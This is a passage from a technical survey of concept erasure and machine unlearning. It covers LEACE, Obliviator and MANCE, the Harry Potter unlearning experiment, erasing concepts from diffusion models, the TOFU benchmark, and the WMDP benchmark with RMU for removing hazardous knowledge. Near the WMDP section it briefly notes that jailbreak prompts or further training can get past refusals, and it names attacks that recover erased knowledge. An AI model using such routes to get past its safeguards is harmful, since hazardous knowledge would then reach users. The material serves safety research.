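Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and erasing it would require finding it first. Going only partway beyond linear erasure can even do harm. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that LEACE reliably made concepts harder for a network to learn, but every quadratic eraser tested could backfire.

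*Shielded Representations* (Iskander et al., 2023), an early approach, repeats INLP's loop with a neural network in place of the linear classifier. Each step uses the network's gradient to move representations so that the network can no longer predict the concept's value from them.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) aim to make representations fully statistically independent of the unwanted concept. Two variables are independent exactly when no function of one is correlated with any function of the other. Their method, Obliviator, measures dependence by summing squared covariances over a large family of smooth functions. In each round, it trains an encoder to lower this measure for the concept while keeping it high for the task and the original representation. It then selects functions of the new representation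 that carry useful information and have no covariance with the concept, and uses them as input to the next round.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on the biographies, where the concept was gender, and on two sets of tweets, where it was race as indicated by dialect. They then tried to recover the concept with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the accuracy of the best one. Obliviator reduced that accuracy to chance on all three datasets. With a BERT model fine-tuned for each task, the best earlier method left it 12 to 14 percentage points above chance.

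Removing gender from BERT's representations made predictions of profession noticeably less accurate, but the loss was mild for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model if the method could also use the profession labels. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss comes from how a particular model mixes gender with profession, and not necessarily from a link in the real world. Some loss is unavoidable, though. Suppose half of a set of biographies are women's, 90 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men are nurses, and everyone else is a surgeon. A prediction that is independent of gender must label the same share of women and men as nurses, so it can be right at most 60 percent of the time.

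The newest of these methods with extensive tests is MANCE (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026). It assumes that the representations of real inputs fill only a thin, curved region of the space of all possible lists of numbers. An edit that moves a representation out of this region is likely to damage other concepts. MANCE trains a small neural network to detect the concept and computes the network's gradient for each representation. It looks up the nearest representations of real inputs and keeps only the part of the gradient along the directions in which these neighbors differ from one another. It limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbors. It repeats this many times, training a fresh network every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and another quick edit that reduces differences in covariance between the groups.

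The text experiments covered 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. Avitan and colleagues tried to erase three concepts from each model's middle layer, for a total of 39 settings: gender, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a response was safe. Each concept had a control that should survive, such as profession for gender. For every method, they picked the edit that erased the most without lowering accuracy on the control by more than a fixed limit. Leakage is the accuracy of a newly trained neural network minus that of always guessing the most common label.

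| Method | Leakage, control loss up to 1 point | Leakage, control loss up to 5 points | Settings at chance, up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| Iskander and colleagues | 9.5 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and its leakage of more than 18 points shows how much nonlinear classifiers can still recover. The averages exclude settings in which a method couldn't stay within the limit. At a limit of one point, this excludes six settings for MANCE++, so its average of 1.6 makes it look somewhat better than it is.

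Gender was the hardest concept to erase because it is closely tied to profession. With an allowed loss of up to one point, MANCE++ reduced gender prediction to chance on 3 of the 13 models, and with up to five points, on 12. Obliviator did so on none. Akbari and colleagues had reduced gender prediction to chance on the same biographies, but without such a limit on the loss. The comparison is also somewhat uncertain, because one of Avitan and colleagues' tables puts Obliviator within the one-point limit in all 39 settings and another in only 13.

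Another 80 settings involved erasing 40 attributes, such as wearing lipstick, from an image model's representations of celebrity photographs. MANCE++ again had low leakage and stayed within the limits in more settings than Obliviator. In the text experiments, a version that took steps of similar size without staying near real representations left 6 to 10 points of leakage, so staying near them seems to help. MANCE takes about eight minutes to erase gender from one model's representations, while LEACE takes a few seconds.

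MANCE comes with no proof of erasure, as Avitan and colleagues acknowledge. They test it with a network that has two layers with 128 hidden units and trains for at most 200 steps, similar to the networks MANCE works against when it erases the concept. A larger network, or one trained on more than their 7,200 examples, might recover more of the concept. After INLP was applied to word vectors, one nonlinear classifier failed completely to recover gender, while another recovered it from the same vectors 85 percent of the time.

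Proofs for nonlinear erasure exist, but they rest on strong assumptions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a function that erases a concept perfectly if representations take only finitely many values and their distribution is known. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses representations and rebuilds them. It proves that the concept is fully protected if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed version is independent of the concept across the whole population, not just in a sample. Training can only approximate these conditions.

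### From attributes to knowledge

Later work on concept removal adopted the idea of finding a concept in a model's activations and changing it there. RMU, for example, alters a language model's activations on hazardous topics. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), which presents a method that edits parameters instead, cites both LEACE and Bolukbasi and colleagues. Concept erasure also set a standard of proof, under which researchers have to state which class of classifiers a method protects against, and a fair test trains a new classifier after the edit instead of reusing the one the method has already defeated. Recovery tests for language models apply the same principle by trying to recover the removed knowledge after the edit.

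Erasing an attribute is a different task from removing knowledge. Gender erasure starts with labeled inputs and succeeds if nobody can tell an input's label from its representation. It isn't meant to make the model forget what women and men are. An owner who wants to remove virology from a language model, by contrast, wants the model to be unable to answer questions about viruses. Hiding from a classifier whether a text is about virology would not ensure that, because the facts could remain in the parameters. A model could also lose all the facts and still recognize that a question is about virology.

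Knowledge of a subject also has no obvious equivalent of the zero-covariance condition. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) proposes that a language model that has unlearned a concept should write coherent text that the model itself would not classify as showing knowledge of the concept. *MPSelectTune* (2026) trains a language model's parameters to perform a main task and unlearn a concept at the same time, and contrasts this with erasing the representations used for prediction. Neither criterion compares the result with a model trained without the concept, and LEACE doesn't either, since its theorem holds for any set of labeled vectors, however the model that produced them was trained.

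## Forgetting whole subjects in text and image generators, 2022 to 2024

By 2023, researchers were trying to remove whole subjects from text and image generators, such as a series of novels, a living painter's style, or nudity. SISA and replay don't work for this because both require a list of the records to delete. The new methods needed only the subject's name or some text about it.

### Why deleting examples no longer fit

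Nobody can list every record from which a model learns a subject. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, point out that earlier unlearning methods assume an identifiable set of training examples, while a model may have learned nudity or an artist's style from a "large and unknown subset" of its data. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the same difficulty for text, where a model learns about Harry Potter from books, blog posts and news articles. Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that if an owner picks a forget set for convenience, the set can miss records that contributed.

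A retrained model still learns the subject from any records the owner missed, just as it still learns from other pages that Paris is the capital of France. Triantafillou and colleagues stated this explicitly in 2026, but the early papers on removing concepts imply it more than they argue for it.

Most people who work with an open model have its parameters but not its training data. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the novels from Llama 2 without access to Meta's training data. They relied on reports that the data included books3, a collection that contains the novels. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) still lists missing or partly disclosed training data as a limit on research. Liu and colleagues conclude that a forget set can be any text that represents the subject, even text written for the purpose, and need not come from the training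 data.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and nearly all these papers give that as a reason to avoid it. Pretraining the smallest Llama 2 took 184,000 GPU-hours. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, spent 150,000 GPU-hours training version 2.0 after filtering explicit images out of the data. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 risky prompts through version 2.0 and an earlier version. The earlier version produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417.

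A model might also deduce a deleted fact from the remaining data. If one page gives a man's birth year and another says that his sister is two years younger, deleting the page with her birthday doesn't hide her age. Liu and colleagues mention that facts can imply one another, but as a reason why it is hard to say what a model should forget. The claim that this also counted against deleting examples is an inference, as is the broader claim that all these difficulties caused the shift. The broader claim is fairly safe, though, because the first papers on removing concepts open with several of these difficulties.

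*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most requests in the literature still concern specific texts, and that researchers who want to remove everything about a person usually do it by collecting texts about that person. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, argue that defining what to forget as a set of records suits privacy, where the aim is to remove particular records, but not safety, where the aim is to stop harmful uses of knowledge. Work on exact deletion also continues, with *FlexOlmo* and Abdullah X's replay system both dating from 2025.

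### Training in reverse

The simplest way to make a language model forget a text is to run training backwards. Ordinary training moves the parameters w so as to lower the loss L on a text x. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, changed the sign, so that each step raises it:

w ← w + η · ∇L(w, x)

This is called gradient ascent. It needs the text to be forgotten and the model, but not the rest of the training data.

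Jang and colleagues tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, using 200-token passages known to be fairly easy to extract. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model could continue it no better than text it had never seen. One of their two measures is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct, which averages 34 percent on unseen text for the largest model. The other is how many ten-token runs in the model's continuations also appear in the true text.

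The table shows what happened when they made each model forget 32 passages at once.

| Parameters | Tokens guessed correctly (%) | Average on nine benchmarks (%) | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model lost almost nothing, and Jang and colleagues estimate that the procedure took 3.5 million times less computation than retraining.

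However, they do not test forgetting by comparing the model with the retrained reference. One of their passages was a list of HarperCollins offices from the back of a book. Before the procedure, the 1.3-billion-parameter model completed the list perfectly. Afterward it reproduced only Australia and part of Canada, then wrote "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great." A publisher prints the same list in many books, so a model retrained without this one copy would probably still have completed it.

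Gradient ascent can wreck a model because it pushes hardest on text the model has already forgotten. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so the loss on that token is −log p. The model computes p from a score for every possible token, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is −(1 − p). Ordinary training therefore raises this score, and gradient ascent lowers it, with strength 1 − p. The push fades as ordinary training improves the model, but during gradient ascent it grows from 0.01 when p is 0.99 to 0.99 when p has fallen to 0.01. Because −log p has no upper limit, gradient ascent never stops by itself, and someone has to halt it before it damages the model.

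Penalizing a model for predicting the text it should forget can also damage its general knowledge of language, because predicting most words in a novel takes knowledge of English rather than of the plot. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of a passage in which Harry introduces himself with the words "My name is". Penalizing the model for predicting "Harry" there mostly makes it unlearn the meaning of "my name is".

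Jang and colleagues saw such damage when they made the models forget 128 passages at once, which substantially lowered benchmark scores at every model size. Splitting the same passages into four groups and forgetting one group after another caused almost no loss. However, *Protecting Privacy Through Approximating Optimal Parameters for Sequence Unlearning in Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods significantly degraded the model as forgetting requests accumulated. The type of text also matters. Ten rounds of ascent on eight passages lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points when the passages were Enron emails and by 4.5 points when they came from patents.

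*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) calls the failure "catastrophic collapse" and replaces gradient ascent with a gentler loss that treats the unwanted text as a rejected answer. Another common remedy is to keep training normally on text that the model should retain. Kale and Harris tested this on pairs of harmful and harmless answers about the same concept, such as cybersecurity. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on both kinds, then applied gradient ascent to the harmful answers and ordinary training to the harmless ones. The model's overlap with the reference answers fell from 0.68 to 0.12 on harmful questions, but it also fell from 0.70 to 0.09 on harmless ones. Both final scores were lower than before the model had seen either kind of answer.

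### The Harry Potter experiment

Eldan and Russinovich trained Llama 2 to replace its prediction for each token in the novels with the one a model that had not been trained on them would make. They call this the generic prediction. Nobody had such a model, so they estimated its predictions in two ways.

The first estimate uses a *reinforced model*, a copy of Llama 2 that they trained further on the novels. This copy brings up Harry Potter at the slightest excuse and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even if nothing in the prompt mentions the books. Tokens whose scores rise during the extra training are probably specific to the books. If v stands for the list of scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens, the generic scores are

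v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the formula lowers the scores that rose and leaves the others unchanged. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a score of 10 and "his" a score of 8 after "Harry went back to class, where he saw", while the reinforced model gives them 11 and 8. The generic score of "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 1 = 5, and "his" stays at 8, so "his" becomes the token to learn.

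This fails in two situations. First, the reinforced model predicts the plot better, so in a particular scene it may score "Hermione" higher and "Ron" lower than the original model does. The formula then penalizes only "Hermione", which makes "Ron" more likely. Second, when the original model already gives a name a very high probability, further training hardly changes the name's score, so the formula barely penalizes it.

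The second estimate comes from replacing names and other expressions peculiar to the books. GPT-4 extracted these from passages and proposed ordinary substitutes, producing a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The original Llama 2 then processed the translated text, and its predictions became the labels for the untranslated text. After "Harry Potter studies", the model should learn to continue as it would for any Jon, perhaps with "art" or "at the local elementary school".

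Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, so they trained the model to continue text containing the real names with something unrelated. Making the model treat "Harry" as "Jon" everywhere would have been simpler, but anyone could then have recovered the story by swapping the names back.

Translation can also teach the model to contradict itself. Given the line "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the method would train the model to finish with "Jon", and models trained this way did produce such inconsistencies. Eldan and Russinovich therefore left repeated names out of the loss within each block of text and lowered the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

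The final method combines the two estimates by replacing v_baseline in the formula with the scores from the translated text. Training on the resulting labels took about 150 steps. The abstract reports about one GPU-hour, but a later passage mentions half an hour on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. Both figures are roughly a hundred thousand times less than the 184,000 GPU-hours of pretraining.

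The fine-tuned model describes Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director" and his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon. The probability that "magic" follows "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22 percent to zero. The familiarity score in the table measures how much the model's completions of 300 prompts revealed about the books, and the other columns show scores on general benchmarks.

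| Training steps | Familiarity | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.663 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.431 | 0.569 | 0.676 |
| 120 | 0.007 | 0.414 | 0.557 | 0.657 |

Both parts of the method contributed. Using the reinforced model alone did not stop Llama 2 from naming Harry's best friends. Replacing names alone could reach the same familiarity score, but with lower benchmark results, such as 0.54 on HellaSwag.

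Eldan and Russinovich report that their model still included Hogwarts when asked for a list of fictional schools. They found only a few such leaks, all at the level of an encyclopedia article, and suspect that these came from material their forget set did not cover, such as merchandise and the theme park. They also warn that their prompts might miss what a determined attacker could extract, that GPT-4's knowledge of the books may have helped to build the dictionary, and that the method may work less well on nonfiction and textbooks, which have fewer unusual names than the novels. They published the model and invited others to attack it. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) states in its full title that removing Harry Potter "is harder than reported".

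A more basic problem is that Eldan and Russinovich set out to imitate a model retrained without the books, but in practice they were removing the whole subject of Harry Potter. A model retrained without the books would still have read the encyclopedia articles, fan sites and film reviews, and would know who Harry Potter is. By that standard, "a British actor" is a worse answer than the original one. They treat the loss of encyclopedia-level knowledge as a side effect that further training could repair. But the text they used for forgetting targeted that knowledge too, since about a third of it consisted of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about the books.

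The invented answers are not evidence of deep forgetting either. In their blog post *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich attribute them to Llama 2's general tendency to make something up when asked about an unfamiliar name. *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter* reports that simple prompting can match the unlearning results of fine-tuning. A prompt changes no parameters, so a model can score well on such tests while retaining everything it learned.

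### Steering an image generator away from a concept

Image generators offer a neater way to estimate what a model would do without a concept, because they already make predictions with and without a prompt. Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, starts with random noise and, over many steps, predicts the noise in the current image and removes some of it. Given the partly cleaned image x at step t, the model can predict the noise with the prompt c, written ε(x, c, t), or without it, written ε(x, t). The difference between the two predictions is the prompt's contribution, which ordinary generation exaggerates to make the picture fit the prompt better.

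Gandikota and colleagues trained a copy of the model to go the other way. When the prompt names the concept to be erased, the copy learns to predict

ε_new(x, c, t) ← ε_old(x, t) − η · [ε_old(x, c, t) − ε_old(x, t)]

where η sets the strength. If the old model predicts 0.2 for some pixel without a prompt and 0.5 with "Van Gogh", the new target at η = 1 is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The copy learns to predict noise as if someone were steering it away from Van Gogh at every step.

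The formula follows from asking for images that are less likely the more they look like the concept:

P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

By Bayes' rule, P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c)/P(x). Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to the image gives

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P_old(x) − η · [∇log P_old(x | c) − ∇log P_old(x)]

In a diffusion model, each of these gradients corresponds to a noise prediction, and substituting the predictions gives the training target.

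Training takes 1,000 small updates and needs no outside images, since the model generates the partly finished pictures of the concept that it is trained on. The owner supplies only the concept's name and chooses which parameters to change. Because the cross-attention layers process the prompt, changing only those removes an artist's style when the prompt names the artist and barely affects other styles. Changing the remaining layers removes a concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, which is what an owner wants for nudity.

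Thirteen people rated from 1 to 5 how likely a picture was to be by the same artist as five real works. Genuine works averaged 3.85, works by similar human artists 3.16, and Stable Diffusion's imitations 3.21. After the erasure, the imitations scored 1.12. Two methods that steer the model during generation, without changing its parameters, reduced the score to 2.00 and 2.22.

Erasing nudity reduced the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. The version trained on filtered data, the closest thing here to a retrained reference, produced 417, so the edit removed more of the concept than retraining did. Either the filter let many explicit images through or the model learned about bodies from images that were not explicit.

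Stronger erasure does more damage to unrelated images. Setting η to 1 removed 83 percent of the nudity and lowered accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7 percent. Setting it to 10 removed 92 percent of the nudity and lowered accuracy by 34 percent. *Obliviate* (2026) finds the same trade-off in newer generators that build an image token by token.

Whole categories of objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten of them, one at a time, and checked the resulting images with an image classifier. Before erasure, the classifier recognized the requested object in 78.2 percent of images on average. Afterward, it recognized the erased object in 12.6 percent and the other nine objects in 63.2 percent. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but damaged the other categories most. When "church" was erased, the model mainly stopped drawing the crosses, and the classifier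 still recognized a church in 54.2 percent of images.

Gandikota and colleagues describe the change as permanent and say that even someone with the model's parameters can't get around it. Five months later, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) challenged that claim for this family of methods.

### Two hundred invented authors

No one could tell how close Eldan and Russinovich had come to a language model without Harry Potter, because no one knew how such a model should behave. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) restored a known forget set by using invented facts. GPT-4 made up 200 authors from assigned attributes such as birthplace, genre and parents' professions, and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. The task is then to make the model forget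 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors.

Because the authors are fictitious, a model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data. Producing the retrained reference also takes only another round of fine-tuning, without the forgotten authors. Maini and colleagues have in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They expect people to use the right to be forgotten mostly for such rare documents, and doubt that forgetting a former president would mean much.

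TOFU measures forgetting with a *truth ratio*. For each question, it compares the average probability of several wrong answers with the probability of a correct one:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(correct answer)^(1/length)

The exponent stops long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The correct answer is paraphrased because the model may have memorized the original wording. For example, one question is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes in. If the model gives a per-token probability of 0.4 to a sentence with "historical fiction" and an average of 0.1 to versions with "romance" and other wrong genres, the ratio is 0.25. A model that was never trained on her might have a ratio near 1, though a good guess from her name could lower it. Because of such guesses, TOFU compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's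 instead of with a fixed number.

The comparison uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test's p-value is the *forget quality*. A value below 0.05 means that the two models' ratios are detectably different, so the unlearning has failed. On the largest forget set, comparing a reference model with one trained on all the data gives a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

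A high value shows only that the test found no difference, and the size of the difference it can find depends on the number of questions. By the usual approximation, the gap must exceed about 0.10 to be significant with 400 questions, and about 0.30 with the 40 questions on two authors. The test also compares one unlearned model with one reference, whereas exact forgetting concerns the distribution of models that a procedure produces. Maini and colleagues considered comparing hundreds of models, as the NeurIPS competition did, but rejected this as too expensive for language models.

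The measure penalizes excessive forgetting. If a method makes the correct answer far less likely than the wrong ones, the ratios overshoot the reference's and the p-value drops again. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports this in some of its runs. The measure can also expose a model that has only learned to refuse, since the model may still assign the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

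Maini and colleagues tried four methods: gradient ascent, two versions that also protect the retained text, and training the model to answer "I do not know". None worked. When they tried to make Llama 2 forget two invented authors, it stayed usable, but its forget quality never rose above 0.01. With more authors to forget, some models passed the forgetting test but became useless. One began an answer about an invented author's plans and ended up repeating "running running running". The damage was worst on material most similar to what was being forgotten. In one run, answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors less so, and general facts hardly at all.

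TOFU became the standard test. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models, and *TULIP* (2026) still reports the same p-value. Researchers also tested whether they could recover the forgotten authors. But TOFU gets its clean reference by removing most of the difficulties that had led researchers away from deleting examples. The forget set is complete, the experimenter has all the fine-tuning data, and no other text mentions the authors.

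### When close copies stay in the data

Real training data usually contains other examples that resemble a deleted one. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an owner removes one example but leaves similar ones. For image classifiers, they added altered versions of some training images, such as handwritten digits, and retrained from scratch without the original. They then used an attack that reconstructs training images from a finished model. Retraining left almost no trace of the deleted image when the data contained no altered versions, but the attack still produced a close likeness when it did.

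For language models, they took questions and answers on harmful topics, such as how to sabotage a neighbor's car, and paraphrased each one many times. They fine-tuned models on the results, then used eight unlearning methods to remove a single version. After seven of the methods, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to the paraphrased questions were still closer to the training answers than before fine-tuning. The eighth damaged the model too badly for it to answer properly. The paraphrases also made the targeted version itself harder to remove.

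The researchers conclude that even retraining does not meet the original definition of unlearning, which they take to mean removing all of an example's influence. Exact forgetting uses retraining as its standard instead, and researchers still disagree about which of the two should be called unlearning. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) defines unlearning so that a model must also change its predictions on paraphrases of the forget set.

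For images, *Forgetting Similar Samples* proposes also deleting the training images most similar to the target. For language models, it proposes adding random noise to the target's representations during unlearning, so that the effect spreads to similar texts. Both methods helped, but the first again requires the owner to find the other records from which a model could learn the same thing, which nobody could do for Harry Potter.

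## Hazardous knowledge and the redirection of representations, 2024

In 2024, safety researchers began using unlearning to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this only suppresses the knowledge. Carefully worded prompts, called jailbreaks, or a little further training can get past the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning would be safer, since a jailbroken model can't reveal knowledge that has been removed. They have in mind a company that keeps its model's parameters private and applies unlearning just before letting the public use it.

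Exact deletion doesn't help here, because no list of records makes up "knowledge useful for weapons". The same virology paper can help both a vaccine developer and an attacker. Yoon and colleagues point out that deciding whether a model should lose only step-by-step bomb instructions or also the chemistry behind them is a question of policy. Developers can filter out some dangerous text before training, but filtering out a whole concept would also remove its harmless uses, as Kale and Harris note. Li and colleagues therefore wanted a method that could remove a whole field of knowledge from a finished model, given only a sample of texts about it.

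### The WMDP benchmark

Li and colleagues built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) to measure such knowledge. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The project cost over $200,000. The biology questions cover topics such as the history of bioweapons and research that makes viruses more dangerous. Most of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them.

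A public list of the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions test knowledge that is a precursor, neighbor or component of the dangerous material. For example, designing a new virus requires first understanding published research on enhancing existing ones, so a model that doesn't know that research probably can't help with the design. Experts flagged questions that seemed too sensitive, and lawyers checked the rest against US export controls.

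This design works only if scores on the public questions track knowledge of the dangerous material. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biosecurity questions they had removed as too sensitive. A model's accuracy on these private questions was close to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

Blind guessing scores 25 percent on average. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is

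k + (1 − k)/4

By this rough formula, a model that scores 63.7 percent knows about 52 percent of the answers, and one that scores 31.2 percent knows about 8 percent. Luck has little effect on the score because there are 1,273 biology questions. A model that guessed on all of them would score between 22.6 and 27.4 percent about 95 percent of the time.

A score near 25 percent shows that the model no longer picks the right letter when asked in the usual way, but not why. The test program takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability, so a model that lacks the facts and a model that can't make sense of the question get the same score. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) demonstrates this with a method that redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing any parameters. The model's score on the cybersecurity questions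 still fell from 43.1 to 26.5 percent.

A high score is also ambiguous, because many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. A model may have memorized an answer without being able to use it, and multiple-choice questions can't test whether it could guide someone through a long project.

### RMU step by step

Li and colleagues introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) together with the benchmark. RMU fine-tunes a model with a loss on its activations instead of its predictions. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. For a chosen layer ℓ, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each activation and scales the resulting vector to length 1. This vector, u, stays fixed throughout training.

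At each step, the program runs a hazardous text through the model being trained. If h_new(t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ for token t, the forget loss is

L_forget = average over tokens of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

where the number c sets the length of the target. Lowering this loss pushes the activations for every hazardous token towards the same point, c·u. The program also runs an ordinary text through both copies and computes the retain loss:

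L_retain = average over tokens of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖²

The L_retain term keeps the activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model, h_old(t). The program then changes the parameters to lower the combined loss L_forget + α · L_retain.

Suppose the layer has two activations, with u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 6.5, so the target is (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token with activations (1, 2) contributes 2.9² + 3.2² = 18.65 to the forget loss. At the start, the retain loss is zero because the two copies are identical. For one of their models, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200. With that setting, a parameter change that shifts both activations on ordinary text by 0.1 adds 1,200 × 0.02 = 24 to the loss, which is more than the 18.65 it could remove by moving the hazardous token to the target. Training therefore favors changes that affect hazardous text and leave ordinary text almost alone.

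RMU updates only layer ℓ and the two layers before it. Within those layers it changes only the feedforward blocks, where Li and colleagues think factual knowledge is stored. They set ℓ to 7 for two of their models and to 15 for the third, and trained for at most 500 steps.

The hazardous biology texts were the research papers on which the benchmark's questions were based. The hazardous cybersecurity texts came from the code-sharing site GitHub, filtered by a language model that rated how much practical detail on hacking each passage contained. The training did not include the benchmark's questions. The ordinary text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better without them, because text so close to the hazardous subjects risked teaching the model the same knowledge again.

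### Why the later layers fail

The layers after ℓ keep their original parameters, so they can still do everything they could before, given the right input. But they receive the text only through the activations from layer ℓ. After RMU, these activations are roughly c·u for every token in a hazardous text, whether the word is "virus" or "temperature", so the later layers can no longer recover the question from them.

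*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the case where the activations equal c·u plus a small random error. The model's scores for the next token then depend mostly on that error, so they should be close to random and the model should have little confidence in any answer. When Dang, Pham and colleagues measured an RMU model, the highest score for each generated token was typically lower than in the original model. Such a model often writes gibberish. When asked about a dangerous modification of influenza, one of Li and colleagues' models repeated "A More" line after line. A later method, ELM, is designed to produce fluent text instead.

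The length of the target matters as well. Dang and colleagues found that with c = 6.5, RMU worked on layers 3 to 10 of a 7-billion-parameter model but not on layers 11 to 31. Activations tend to get longer from layer to layer. In the early layers they were shorter than 6.5 and grew towards the target during training, while in the later layers they were already longer and hardly changed. Adaptive RMU addresses this by making the target five times as long as the original activations for each text. At layer 7, this lowered the biology score from RMU's 28.8 percent to 23.7 percent, which is within the range of guessing. The general knowledge score also fell, from 56.8 to 55.0 percent.

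### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open chat models: Zephyr (7 billion parameters), Yi (34 billion) and Mixtral (a mixture of experts). They removed hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they weren't sure that the gain in safety would justify the loss of useful knowledge. The table shows percentages of correct answers. The last five rows come from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 57 subjects.

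| Test | Zephyr | Yi | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
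| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Earlier methods did far worse. SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter more for the hazardous text than for other text, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 50.2 percent but cut its MMLU score to 40.7. RMU also barely affected the models' ability to hold a conversation. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, which tests this ability, fell from 7.33 to 7.10.

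Although the MMLU average dropped only slightly, scores fell sharply in the subjects closest to the removed ones. Zephyr and Yi did no better than guessing on the virology questions, which are introductory and harmless. Li and colleagues attribute this to the Wikipedia text, which doesn't distinguish the dangerous part of virology from the rest. Removing ordinary school subjects from Zephyr also affected related subjects. Removing law lowered its score on law from 56.7 to 27.8 percent and its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, from 71.3 to 37.0 percent. Removing economics was more precise and lowered the econometrics score by only about four points.

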